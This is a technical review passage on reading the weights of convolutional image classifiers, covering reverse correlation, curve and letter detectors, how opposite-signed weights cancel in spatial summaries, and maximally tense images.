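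Kobayashi and Shouno found that 13 first-layer channels in ResNet34 gave zero output after pooling for every validation image, compared with two in the network without skip connections. The kernels of these silent channels can still be drawn, and each has a best input. The layers above also have substantial weights on these channels. When Kobayashi and Shouno added positive noise to all 13, the network's loss, a measure of its classification error, rose by 1.27. A second-layer map drawn from the weights alone would therefore include weights that have no effect on ordinary photographs. Multiplying each slice of the map by its channel's mean activity would remove them.

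### Reverse correlation

Averaging inputs according to the response is an old method in physiology, where it goes by the name reverse correlation. One shows random patterns x, records the response y to each, and averages x weighted by y. With independent, normally distributed pixels of variance one, the average for a first-layer unit is the kernel itself. A deeper unit has no kernel over pixels, but the average still has a simple meaning:

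average of y·x = average gradient of y

In the three-pixel network, this average is exactly half the expanded weights, so the two correlate perfectly. Yet the expanded weights give the wrong preferred input for this network under the energy limit. A reading from weights and a reading from responses can therefore agree and both be wrong about the preferred input, because both average over cases in which different rectifiers are active.

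The average also fails for a unit that responds equally to a pattern and its negative, as AlexNet's unit 132 nearly does, because the two cancel. The standard remedy is to compute how pairs of pixels vary together when the response is high. For a unit with the response (w·x)², where w has length one, the response-weighted average of the products of pixel pairs is the matrix

I + 2wwᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and wwᵀ is the table of products of pairs of weights. Its leading eigenvector is w, with a value of 3, while every direction perpendicular to w has a value of 1. The pattern reappears, although its sign remains unknown.

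*Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (2021) applied both versions to all the convolutional units of VGG16. The study also measured each unit's preferred orientation and stripe width with gratings, and its preferred image categories with photographs. In the third and fourth blocks of layers, the covariance method recovered fields that predicted these measured preferences. This is evidence for the recovered fields, because a field could look plausible and still not match the separate measurements. But the result covers only the middle of the network, where maximum fields run from 24 to 92 pixels, and it tests one response-based reading against another.

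The covariance method also needs many stimuli for a reliable estimate, and the number grows quickly with field size. A field of 24 by 24 pixels in three colours has 1,728 values and about 1.5 million distinct pairs, while a field of 92 by 92 pixels has over 300 million pairs. The method would be easy to apply to the first four layers of VGG16, where fields are at most 14 pixels wide and a comparison with expanded weights would be most informative.

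### Letters traced to first-layer filters

A reading of a unit's weights has to account for more when separate tests have already shown how the unit behaves. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) studied how a network distinguishes words such as FORM and FROM. They used CORnet-Z, a small network whose four convolutional layers are named after visual areas in the brain (V1, V2, V4 and IT). They trained it first on ImageNet, then on ImageNet plus images of 1,000 written words.

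Each unit was shown four-letter strings containing one letter that it prefers and three copies of the letter that it prefers least. The position of the string in the image varied, as did the position of the preferred letter within the string. Some units in the second layer responded to their letter only at a fixed place in the image, while others responded only when it was at the edge of a word. Adding spaces between the letters showed that the edge units were detecting the blank next to the letter. One edge unit, for example, responded most to a J at the start of a word, but it also responded to a J in the middle if a space came before it.

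Agrawal and Dehaene then traced second-layer units back to the 64 kernels of the first layer. For each unit, they summed the weights in every 3 by 3 slice, multiplied each sum by the activity of its first-layer channel, and picked the five channels with the largest products. Of the four units they show, the two that detect spaces draw mainly on kernels for a single edge between light and dark, which suit the broad outline of a word. The two that respond to a letter at a fixed place draw mainly on ridge detectors, kernels for a dark line with white on both sides, which suit the strokes of letters.

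This is a better test than comparing pictures because the two types of unit were identified using letter strings before anyone looked at the weights, and the weights then provided a sensible explanation for the difference. However, the test covers only four units, and Agrawal and Dehaene do not report how often the pattern holds across the layer. The ranking also depends on the channels' activity as well as the weights.

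The summing step also discards position, which matters especially for these units. Agrawal and Dehaene kept the signs of the weights because rectified inputs are never negative, so a negative weight can only reduce the response. This justifies distinguishing excitation from inhibition, but not adding the two together within a slice. A natural design for a unit that responds to a letter on the right and a blank on the left has positive weights on the right of a slice and negative weights on the left. Those weights could sum to nearly zero, and the slice would drop out of the ranking even though it detects the space. The tracing therefore supports a reading of which first-layer patterns a unit uses, but not of where in the kernel it uses them.

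### Curve detectors and a hand-built copy

A more demanding test is to build a new network from the account of the weights and see whether it behaves like the original. The best-known attempt concerns ten units in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. Each responds to curves at a particular orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2020) first established what these units respond to. It concentrated on unit 379, whose response is positive in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the unit's responses. His categories were curves that fit the unit's optimised image, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation, and patches with no curve. Responses differed clearly between the categories. They were strongest for curves that fit the optimised image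 and most negative for curves at the wrong orientation, while straight lines mostly gave responses near zero.

Weak responses are much more common than strong ones, so the patches that excite the unit most are a poor guide to its usual activity. When the researchers weighted each level of response by how often it occurs, good and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. They attributed the rest to noisy images and to labelling errors, such as faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, since tracing the responses back through the weights revealed subtle curves in many of the unlabelled patches. But for much of the output, the label "curve detector" still depends on the researchers' interpretation.

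They also drew curves of every orientation and a wide range of radii, which produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Simple drawings can therefore excite a unit strongly if they contain the right shape, so Fu's results with bars do not show that units beyond the first layer need natural images. The drawings also showed that the unit responds partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, and to angles when one of their two lines follows the direction of the curve. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature can shift its response by several standard deviations.

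To explain the response to a particular image, *Curve Detectors* multiplies each output of mixed3a by its weight. The response is a weighted sum, so these products plus the bias should add up to it exactly. If there is a bottleneck between the two blocks, the sum is exact only as far back as the bottleneck, which has its own rectification. The researchers then generated an image that excites the contributing mixed3a units in proportion to their products, rather than drawing the products as a map. This separates curves from the objects that contain them. For example, many of the unit's top patches show clocks, and the generated images show the curve of the rim.

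In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues studied how the weights of a trained network combine edges into lines and lines into curves over several layers. They then wrote the weights of a new network by hand, following the same scheme, without training it on any images. When both networks were shown drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built units approximated the trained ones. The hand-built units are less robust to changes of colour and texture, which hardly affect the trained ones.

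The match between the hand-built network and the natural curve units is the strongest evidence that reading weights beyond the first layer can correctly identify both a pattern and its arrangement. A curve depends on where its edges lie relative to each other, so a scheme with the right edges in the wrong places would not have produced these responses. However, the match shows only that the scheme is sufficient to detect drawn curves. The natural units may also use mechanisms that the hand-built network lacks, as their tolerance of colour and texture suggests. Curve units are also a favourable case, because their optimised images, top patches and responses to drawings all indicate the same shape.

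## Why positive and negative weights mislead a spatial summary

In the three-pixel network, a single negative weight made the expanded weights give the wrong preferred input. An AlexNet second-layer kernel has 1,200 weights, and any of them can be negative. The effect of a negative weight on the preferred input depends on whether the channels below can vary independently, and the arithmetic is simplest if they can.

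### The best input when no channel can be negative

Write K for the kernel and z for the rectified outputs that it reads, each as a long list. Suppose that z has length one and no negative entries. Let K⁺ be the kernel with its negative weights replaced by zero, and let K⁻ hold the sizes of the negative weights, with zeros elsewhere. Then

K·z = K⁺·z − K⁻·z ≤ K⁺·z ≤ ‖K⁺‖

The first inequality holds because K⁻ and z contain no negative numbers, and the second follows from Cauchy-Schwarz. Both become equalities when z = K⁺/‖K⁺‖. The best input is therefore proportional to the positive weights and is zero in every channel with a negative weight.

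For the kernel (3, −2, 4, −6), the best input with a total energy of 1 is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), which gives a weighted sum of 5. Cauchy-Schwarz applied to the whole kernel gives an upper bound of 8.1, but reaching it requires negative inputs, which rectification rules out. Changing the −6 to −60 or to 0 leaves the best input and its sum the same. If we instead limit each channel to values between 0 and 1, the best input is (1, 0, 1, 0), whatever the size of the negative weights.

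A negative weight thus marks a feature whose presence lowers the response. Like the pictures for single kernel positions, a preferred image cannot show this directly, so one has to add the feature and see whether the response falls. In the example, raising the fourth channel from 0 to 0.5 lowers the sum from 5 to 2.

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* illustrates the purpose of negative weights with a banana unit that must not respond to duck bills. The negative weights cancel the excitation that a yellow, curved bill would otherwise cause. A strongly negative response to a duck does not help the network, because rectification discards it.

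Some functions are impossible without them. Suppose a unit should respond to either of two features, a and b, but not to both together, where each is 0 or 1. This is the XOR function, and one way to compute it is

y = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

With one feature present, y is 1. With both present, the first term rises to 2 and the second cancels it, so y is 0. If all the weights were positive or zero, adding a feature could never lower the response, so no such network could compute XOR.

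A kernel can also have no positive weights. Its best input is then all zeros, and its response to that input is the bias, so it needs a positive bias to respond to anything. InceptionV1's black-and-white detector comes close to this, so a map of its positive weights would be nearly blank. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) describes the detector roughly as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …).

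### Opposite detectors share their pixels

In a real network the channels can't vary independently, because they depend on the same pixels. The clearest case is a pair of first-layer kernels that are negatives of each other, w and −w. Without biases, their outputs are ReLU(r) and ReLU(−r), where r = w·x, so only one of them can be active at a time.

Suppose a second-layer unit has a weight of 2 on the first output and −2 on the second. The positive weight favours images in which r is positive. The negative weight favours images in which the second output is zero, as it is whenever r is positive. Both weights therefore favour the same edge despite their opposite signs. Together they contribute exactly 2r, as if there were no rectification between the layers.

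Pairs of kernels that are roughly negatives of each other are common in early layers. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) paired each AlexNet kernel with the kernel in the same layer that had the lowest cosine similarity to it. In the first layer, these similarities were mostly well below zero, while those for random kernels were only slightly negative. The difference shrank in deeper layers. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* reports that striped first-layer kernels almost always come with their negatives, in InceptionV1 and in other networks.

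Shang and colleagues suspected that rectification caused the opposite pairs, because ReLU removes the negative half of r and a network that needs both signs has to learn a second kernel to recover it. They tested this by passing on both ReLU(r) and ReLU(−r) for every kernel. In a network trained on ImageNet with this change in its first four layers, the opposite pairs disappeared from those layers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, a network with the change and half as many kernels had an average error of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original. Both results suggest that the ordinary network used part of its capacity to learn the same patterns twice.

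### A blank weight map

Take four pixels in a row, x(0) to x(3), with values between 0 and 1. Channel L detects bright-to-dark edges, reading from left to right, and channel D detects dark-to-bright ones:

L(i) = ReLU(x(i) − x(i+1))
D(i) = ReLU(x(i+1) − x(i))

A second-layer unit with no bias has weights (2, 0, −2) on L and (−2, 0, 2) on D at the three positions i = 0, 1 and 2. In the table, excitation is the sum of the unit's positive contributions and suppression is the sum of its negative ones.

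| Image | Pixels | Excitation | Suppression | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark bar | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bright bar | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| One edge on the left | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stripes | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uniform | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all images, the unit's response ranges from −4 for a bright bar to 4 for a dark bar. Yet the signed sum of its weights across the channels is (0, 0, 0). A reader of that map would conclude that the unit responds to nothing, or that position doesn't matter to it.

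The absolute sum, (4, 0, 4), shows that the weights lie at the two ends, but not what the unit prefers there. Reversing every sign in the kernel gives a unit that prefers a bright bar but has the same absolute sum.

Without its negative weights, the unit would still respond most strongly to the dark bar, with a response of 4, but its response to stripes would rise from 0 to 2. The negative weights make the unit more selective without changing its best image or its response to that image, so neither could reveal them.

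Since L(i) − D(i) is simply x(i) − x(i+1), the response can also be written in pixels:

y = 2x(0) − 2x(1) − 2x(2) + 2x(3)

This holds for every image. Expanded weights with a slope of ½ for each rectifier give exactly these numbers, and a slope of 1 doubles them. Expansion therefore perfectly describes the unit with the blank weight map.

### Blank expanded weights

The reverse can happen too. Let a and b be two pixels, and let a second-layer unit add the outputs of two opposite detectors:

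y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|

Both second-layer weights are 1, so nothing cancels in the weight map, which shows a weight of 2 at a single position. The expanded weights are (1, −1) through one detector and (−1, 1) through the other. They add up to (0, 0), and changing the slope doesn't change this sum.

The unit nevertheless responds whenever the two pixels differ. For inputs of length one, it has two best images, (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each gives 1.41. Gradient ascent finds the one with the same brighter pixel as the starting image. If the starting image is uniform, it may not change at all, because programs usually set ReLU's slope to 0 when its input is zero.

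This example also shows how the formula for independent channels can fail. With two weights of 1, its solution has both detectors equally active, which no image can produce. In the dark-bar unit, by contrast, the channels with positive weights are at different ends, and one image can activate both.

The two examples are extremes of one formula. If a unit has weights p and q on a pair of opposite detectors, their joint contribution is

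p·ReLU(r) + q·ReLU(−r) = ½(p − q)·r + ½(p + q)·|r|

The first term depends on the direction of the contrast, and the second depends only on its size. A signed sum across channels keeps p + q, so it loses the first term, while expansion keeps p − q and loses the second.

| Weights (p, q) | Contribution | Signed sum | Expanded weights (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 2r | 0 | 4w |
| (2, 2) | 2 × the size of r | 4 | 0 |
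| (2, 0) | 2·ReLU(r) | 2 | 2w |

Comparing the two summaries is therefore more informative than choosing one. If a position is blank in the signed sum but prominent after expansion, the unit probably prefers one direction of contrast there. If the position is prominent in the signed sum but blank after expansion, the unit may respond to either direction.

### Errors of position

Even when no weights cancel, a spatial summary can put the preferred pattern in the wrong place. Suppose a unit reads only channel L, with weights (3, 0, −3). A bright-to-dark edge at the left position excites the unit, and the same edge at the right position suppresses it. The absolute map is (3, 0, 3), so its centre of mass is at the middle position, where the weight is zero. In an AlexNet second-layer kernel with its weight split evenly between the two outer columns, the centre of mass would be 16 pixels from each.

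The dark-bar unit's centre of mass is also in the middle, which is sensible because that is where the bar goes. The same position is wrong for the other unit, and the absolute map can't distinguish the two cases. Fu met a related problem in maps of responses that had split into separate islands. The centre of mass tended to fall between the islands, while the peak and the fitted Gaussian usually fell on one of them. He regards the choice of measure as largely a matter of how one defines a receptive field.

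The peak can be more misleading than the centre of mass. If the weights on L are (2, 0, −5), the absolute map peaks on the right, where an edge suppresses the unit most. An edge on the left alone gives a response of 2, and an edge on the right alone gives −5. Keeping the signs doesn't fix the centre of mass. For the same weights, the formula gives (−2 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 2.3, which is more than one position beyond the kernel's right edge, and for (3, 0, −3) it divides by zero.

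The errors differ in what one would have to recover to correct them:

| Error | Example | Summary | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation across channels | L (2, 0, −2), D (−2, 0, 2) | Signed sum is blank | Prefers a dark bar |
| Cancellation across layers | Size of a − b | Expanded weights are blank | Responds to either contrast |
| Centre of mass between opposed regions | L (3, 0, −3) | Centre in the middle | Prefers an edge on the left |
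| Peak that marks suppression | L (2, 0, −5) | Peak on the right | Prefers an edge on the left |

### Separate maps for each sign

Splitting the weights into positive and negative maps corrects both position errors. For L (2, 0, −5), the positive map is (2, 0, 0) and the negative map is (0, 0, 5), so the peak and centre of mass of each map locate weights of a single sign.

For the dark-bar unit, both maps are (2, 0, 2). They improve on a blank map by showing that each end can both excite and suppress the unit. But the bright-bar unit has the same two maps. Only the separate slices for L and D distinguish the units, so the split must come before the sum over channels, or one must group the channels first.

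Factorisation can do the grouping. With positions as rows and channels as columns, the dark-bar kernel is a single product of the map (2, 0, −2) and the recipe L − D, which singular value decomposition finds. One-sided NMF, which allows no negative numbers in the recipe, needs two factors, L with (2, 0, −2) and D with (−2, 0, 2). Both methods describe the kernel completely, but adding the two NMF maps together would make them cancel again.

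Expanded weights can also be split by sign, but only before the routes are added. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* treats positive and negative influences separately when it connects distant layers. For the unit that computes |a − b|, each pixel has one route with a weight of 1 and one with −1. The positive and negative maps are then both (1, 1), so the connection no longer cancels to zero.

The split maps don't show which pixels work together. Units that compute |a + b| and |a − b| have the same two maps, but the best images for |a + b| are two equally bright pixels or two equally dark ones. That unit gives no response to (0.71, −0.71), which is a best image for |a − b|.

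### Pairing opposite detectors

To apply the formula for p and q directly, one can pair every channel with its opposite, as Shang and colleagues did, and replace the two weights at each position with ½(p − q) and ½(p + q).

For the dark-bar unit, the contrast-dependent map is (2, 0, −2) and the other map is blank. The first map describes a bright-to-dark edge on the left and a dark-to-bright edge on the right, which together form a dark bar. The bright-bar unit gives (−2, 0, 2), so the two units no longer look alike. For |a − b|, the contrast-dependent weight is 0 and the other is 1, which correctly describes a unit that responds to an edge of either contrast. Pairing therefore resolves both examples using only the weights.

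A spatial summary needs both numbers for every pair because trained units don't follow a single rule. Shang and colleagues studied an ImageNet network whose first seven layers passed on both signs of every response, so all the pairs were exact. They compared the next layer's weights on the two halves of each pair. The average correlation was 0.37 for the first layer and 0.18 for the second, compared with 0.17 and 0.16 for unmatched channels. These are probably averages of absolute values, since unmatched channels would otherwise average close to zero. Either way, the next layer did not simply copy or reverse the weights from one half to the other.

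In an ordinary network, the paired kernels are only approximately opposite. If two kernels have a cosine of −0.9 and no biases, both activate on about 7% of images made of random, independent pixels, compared with 0% for exact opposites and 25% for unrelated kernels. Negative biases can also keep both detectors inactive on a weak edge, and positive biases can keep both active. A kernel's closest opposite may have a closer opposite of its own, which makes the matching one-sided. In the original AlexNet, a second-layer unit receives input from only half of the first-layer channels, so a kernel's opposite may be in the other half.

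Pooling is a more serious obstacle. Suppose L and D each pass on only their largest value over the three positions. A dark bar and a bright bar then both give 1 in both channels, so no second-layer weights could distinguish them. The same can happen in AlexNet when both sides of a thin bar lie within one pooling window. Shang and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they asked how well an image can be recovered from such pairs. Their proof for layers with pooling has to assume that each pooling region contains at most one shifted copy of each kernel's pattern. Pairing suits the second layer of VGG16 better, since no pooling comes before it.

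### Gradients grouped by case

Gradients taken at many images don't require opposite kernels to match. For |a − b|, the gradient is (1, −1) when a is larger and (−1, 1) when b is larger. Averaging the gradients over a balanced set of images gives zero, but grouping them gives both patterns. Singular value decomposition returns a single pattern, (0.71, −0.71), with a positive coefficient for half the images and a negative one for the rest.

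For the dark-bar unit, the gradient is (2, −2, −2, 2) at every image whose neighbouring pixels differ. The gradients therefore form only one group, which shows that the rectifiers make no difference to this unit's response.

Grouping becomes harder as the number of channels grows. With k rectified channels, there can be up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and silent channels, although many cannot occur because the channels share input pixels. One therefore has to group gradients by similarity and decide how many groups to keep. If a group mixes opposed cases, their gradients cancel in the average, just as the expanded weights did.

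A gradient also leaves out any suppression that the image doesn't trigger. For the unit with weights (2, 0, −5) on L, the gradient at the image (1, 0, 0, 0) is (2, −2, 0, 0), which doesn't include the −5. The stripes (1, 0, 1, 0) activate both edges, and the gradient becomes (2, −2, −5, 5). The set of images must therefore include some that contain the suppressing feature, and a unit's top patches are unlikely to contain it.

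*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* gives a method for finding such images. The method multiplies each channel's output by the gradient of the unit's response with respect to that output, then adds up the positive and negative products separately. When the channels feed the unit directly, the gradient is just the weight, and the two totals are the excitation and suppression in the table for the dark-bar unit. In that table, stripes and a uniform image both give a response of 0, but the stripes have an excitation of 2 and a suppression of 2. The paper calls images with large amounts of both "maximally tense", and the negative weights visibly prevent a response in these images.

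The paper surveys the cases for one unit with an attribution atlas. It starts with 100,000 photographs and keeps the 10,000 with the largest sets of products, regardless of the unit's response. A program places photographs with similar products close together on a flat map, averages the products in each cell of a grid, and generates an image for each average. The atlas can show excitation, suppression and the mixture of the two in different places, but a coarse grid can hide opposed cases because each cell is an average.

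The products are easiest to trust across only a few layers. When the paper traced class scores back through several networks, the sum of the products followed the score closely at most layers but much less closely at the pixels. For an early unit, it is safer to group the products at the layer just below and then look at what each channel there detects.

Simultaneous excitation and suppression doesn't always mean that a feature must be absent. In the same paper, small networks were trained to compute the absolute values of six separate numbers. Twelve hidden units are enough to do this exactly, with two for each number. With only ten, eight or six, the numbers had to share hidden units, which is called superposition. Feeding in one number then both excited and suppressed the unrelated outputs for the other five. The negative weights cancelled interference between the numbers. According to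 the paper, there should be less of this in early layers, because sharing works best for features that are rarely present, and edges are in almost every image.

### The largest achievable gradient

*Visualizing Weights* describes a best-case gradient, which for a pixel is the largest value that the derivative of the response with respect to that pixel can reach over all images. For |a − b|, the largest derivative is 1 for both pixels and the smallest is −1. These values show the connection that vanished from the expanded weights, and that either pixel can raise or lower the response.

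For the dark-bar unit, the largest and smallest derivatives are both (2, −2, −2, 2), so the method gives the whole pattern. Adding up only the positive routes would give 4 for the first pixel, 2 through L and 2 through D. The gradient can't reach 4 because L and D are never active together at the same position. The sum is easy to compute from the weights, but it is only an upper limit on the gradient.

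Finding the true maximum requires a search over images, and gradient ascent doesn't help. The gradient changes only when some unit switches on or off, so a small change to the image usually leaves the gradient unchanged. One can use the largest value found in a set of photographs, but the set may not include a rare image that produces a larger one.

The largest derivatives for different pixels may also come from different images. In a unit that computes |a − b|, the derivative for a is 1 only when a is larger, and the derivative for b is 1 only when b is larger. The map of largest derivatives is therefore (1, 1), which wrongly suggests that the unit prefers two bright pixels. A unit that computes |a + b| has the same map, and two bright pixels do excite it. To tell these units apart, one has to record the whole gradient at the image where each maximum occurs.

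## Measured cases of units with excitation and suppression

Unit 132 in AlexNet's second layer behaves much like the constructed unit that computes |a − b|. To find out why, Fu looked at the output of each slice of its kernel separately and picked the slices whose maps most resembled the whole unit's. The first-layer kernels behind those slices detect edges at various orientations and with either direction of contrast. In each selected slice, all weights in the two right-hand columns are negative.

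Fu's test with a square and its negative used channels 5 and 47. One marks the square's left edge and the other its right edge, and they swap when the contrast reverses. Both slices have their negative weights on the same side, so the swap barely changes the sum.

The negative columns make the unit favour one side of a border. Suppose the five columns of both slices have the values 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, and place an edge at the centre of the field. If this is the right edge of a narrow square, the square's left edge falls under the left-hand columns, and the response is 1 + 1 = 2. If it is the left edge, the square's right edge falls under the negative columns, and the response is 1 − 1 = 0. The unit therefore prefers an object on the left of the border, as Fu reports. The negative columns are centred 8 and 16 pixels from the middle column, so this explanation applies only to objects narrow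 enough for both edges to fit in the field.

Choosing slices because they resemble the unit's output favours slices that fit the account. The thesis also gives no border-ownership score for the complete unit. However, the weights and the responses are consistent on the role of the negative columns. A signed sum over the two channels would preserve their left-right pattern, which expanded weights would largely lose.

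For unit 2 of the same layer, Fu shows responses but no kernel. Objects at the left of the field, slightly above the middle, excite the unit, and objects in the centre suppress it. Guided backpropagation and bars both show these two regions. The five patches that excite the unit most all have a bright spot on the left.

The five patches that suppress unit 2 most all come from the left border of a photograph and have bright spots in the middle of the field. The left part of the field lies outside the image, where padding in the second layer sets every channel to exactly zero, so nothing there can excite the unit. In the interior of a photograph, the exciting channels would rarely all be zero at once. The lowest responses therefore depend on the padding as well as the bright spots.

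### Texture boundaries in InceptionV1

Fine texture excites the high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a on one side and suppresses them on the other. The detectors share two groups of channels, one for fine texture and one for coarse. *Visualizing Weights* lists the five largest members of each group. Their weights range from 0.93 down to 0.55 in the fine group and from 0.44 down to 0.34 in the coarse group, so no single channel represents either kind of texture.

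In the next block, unit 345 of mixed3b combines high-low frequency detectors that face in both directions. It detects an object's boundary whichever side has the finer texture. Channel 89 of conv2d2, two layers back, has strong weights to the detectors that feed unit 345, but its expanded weights to unit 345 itself are close to zero.

The unit works roughly like |a − b|, where a and b are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. Adding fine texture on the left raises the response when the right side is smooth and lowers it when the right side is already textured. The expanded weights average these two effects, which cancel out, so neither is visible in the weights.

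*Visualizing Weights* supports its account of unit 345 with diagrams of the weights. A direct test would switch off channel 89 on one side at a time, using some images where the other side is textured and some where it is smooth, and record how the unit's response changes.

### Images that minimise the response

Mixed-sign units like these are common. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* plots the weights of several networks trained on ImageNet and finds that slightly more than half are negative in each network. The count does not include the size of the weights or the activity of their channels, so it does not mean that suppression outweighs excitation. But a method that shows only what excites a unit leaves about half of the weights unexplained.

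To find what suppresses a unit, one can look for the input that gives the lowest response. For a first-layer unit under the energy limit, Cauchy-Schwarz gives this input as −√E · w/‖w‖. This is the preferred input with every sign reversed, so in this layer it adds nothing that the kernel doesn't already show. The photographs that produce the lowest responses in InceptionV1's first-layer units roughly fit this pattern, in that a unit excited most by orange above black is suppressed most by black above orange.

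Above the first layer, the minimising input adds information that the maximising input lacks. If the four channels of the kernel (3, −2, 4, −6) can vary independently but cannot be negative, the input of energy 1 that minimises the weighted sum is (0, 0.32, 0, 0.95), which is proportional to the sizes of the negative weights and gives −6.3. The maximising input, (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), gives 5. Multiplying each input by its weighted sum and adding the results recovers the whole kernel. In a real network the channels share pixels, so they cannot all vary independently and the recovery would be incomplete.

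Beyond the first layer, people find it hard to see how the images that minimise a feature's response relate to those that excite it. The same paper tested 48 people on 15 features from each of three depths of InceptionV1: the first convolution, mixed4a and mixed5a. For each feature, participants saw six image crops that strongly excite it, then picked from nine more the one it would respond to most and the one it would respond to least. The remaining seven crops had enough visual content to strongly activate the layer as a whole, but they excited the feature only modestly.

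Participants picked the exciting crop well at all three depths. They picked the minimising crop significantly better in the first layer than in the two deeper ones (p ≈ 0.00001). The experiment tested directions found by grouping the layer's activity, not single units, and it tested no layers between the first layer and mixed4a. It therefore does not show whether people could relate the two kinds of image for a second-layer unit.

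*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* also objects that a minimising image reveals little about what the negative weights are for, because rectification discards the size of a negative response.

### Images that excite and suppress at once

The paper therefore uses maximally tense images. For each earlier output i, Sᵢ is that output multiplied by the gradient of the unit's response with respect to it. E⁺ is the sum of the positive Sᵢ, and E⁻ is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. A tense image makes both E⁺ and E⁻ large. If the earlier layer feeds the unit directly, the response is E⁺ − E⁻ plus the bias.

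The four-channel kernel is an example of what such an image can reveal. The unit has no bias, and the tense input in the table has the largest equal amounts of excitation and suppression possible with an energy of 1.

| Input | Channel values | E⁺ | E⁻ | Output after ReLU | Output without the negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Minimising | (0, 0.32, 0, 0.95) | 0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
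| Tense | (0.47, 0.20, 0.63, 0.59) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |

Deleting the negative weights changes the output only for the tense input, raising it from 0 to 78% of the maximum. The unit's maximum and minimum responses do not show that the negative weights prevent this false alarm.

The paper's tense images are ImageNet photographs. For each unit, the paper keeps photographs whose response is just below zero, apparently within half a standard deviation (the printed condition seems to be missing a minus sign), ranks them by E⁺ + E⁻, and draws from the top ten. Because the response is near zero, the two totals are almost equal, so a photograph needs both strong excitation and strong suppression to rank near the top.

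The main example is unit 379 of mixed3b, the curve detector. Some photographs are tense, meaning they both excite and suppress the unit, because a curve at its preferred orientation lies in one part of the field and a curve at the opposing orientation lies in another. A heatmap with separate colours for the two signs makes these easy to understand. In other tense photographs, some channels excite the unit and different channels suppress it at the same position. A heatmap then marks the same spot for both effects, and these images are harder to interpret, according to the paper.

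To separate the two influences at a single spot, the paper optimises a pair of images for each tense photograph. It splits S into its positive part and the sizes of its negative part, then maximises the following for each part in turn:

(h(x) · S)ᵖ⁺¹ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖S‖)ᵖ

Here h(x) is the earlier layer's activity for image x, and S is the chosen part. The expression equals the dot product multiplied by the p-th power of the cosine. A program could raise the dot product by making the whole layer more active, including channels unrelated to S, or raise the cosine with a faint image that hardly activates the layer. Multiplying the two lowers the score of both kinds of image. Starting from noise gives a new image of the exciting or suppressing features, and starting from the photograph exaggerates the features already in it.

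The paper reports results for 20 random units in each of five layers of InceptionV1, with both kinds of image built from ten tense photographs per unit. As intended, images made from the positive part raised the unit's response, and images made from the negative part lowered it. This is a useful check because the procedure targets a pattern of activity in the earlier layer rather than the unit's response.

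The attribution atlas for unit 9 of mixed3b includes photographs that contain both coarse, low-frequency patterns and features that excite the unit. The unit responds only moderately to these photographs, and the paper concludes that its negative weights restrain it when both are present. Images optimised to maximise or minimise the response cannot show this, because each removes the features that the other contains. The minimising image contains coarse patterns, and on its own it could suggest that the unit's function is to detect their absence.

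A tense image can still mislead if unrelated features share channels, as they do in the small networks that compute absolute values. The paper repeated that test with networks trained to compute six separate XOR functions. With twelve hidden units, turning on both inputs of a pair excited the pair's output through an OR unit and suppressed it through an AND unit, as XOR requires. With fewer hidden units, the same inputs also excited and suppressed the outputs of unrelated pairs.

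In a photograph classifier, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the paper looked for an indirect sign of such sharing. It took 20 random units per layer, listed each unit's top images, and divided the number of different images by the total number of entries in the lists. With 100 images per unit, this ratio would be 1 if all 2,000 images differed and 0.05 if every unit had the same 100. The ratio was close to 1 throughout InceptionV1 for the images that excite units most, but fell substantially in the deeper layers for images with the largest totals of excitation and suppression.

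Some photographs were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features. Most showed one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. The paper takes this as a sign of shared channels, but these photographs may instead activate the whole layer strongly. Either way, a tense image is weaker evidence about the particular unit in a deep layer than in an early one.

Batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each channel between layers, is a separate source of error. The sum of the Sᵢ tracked the class scores much less closely in a version of VGG with batch normalisation than in one without it. The shifts add constants, which products of gradients and activity leave out. ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout, so the method needs more care there than in AlexNet or the original VGG16.

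### Counting opponent units from responses

A unit's responses alone can also show whether it is both excited and suppressed. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, borrow a definition from physiology in which a unit is opponent if at least one stimulus in a set raises its response above a baseline and another lowers it below. The baseline is the unit's response to a black image (all inputs zero). A unit is non-opponent if the stimuli only raise or only lower its response, and unresponsive if none of them changes it.

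The test for spatial opponency uses grey gratings at many angles, frequencies and phases. The test for colour opponency uses uniform fields at full saturation, one for each whole-degree hue. A unit that passes both tests is double opponent.

An opponent first-layer unit must have both positive and negative weights. The stimuli have no negative pixel values, so a kernel with only positive weights can never respond below its baseline, and one with only negative weights can never respond above it. A unit with weights of both signs is not necessarily opponent, because its positive weights may outweigh the negative ones for every stimulus in the set.

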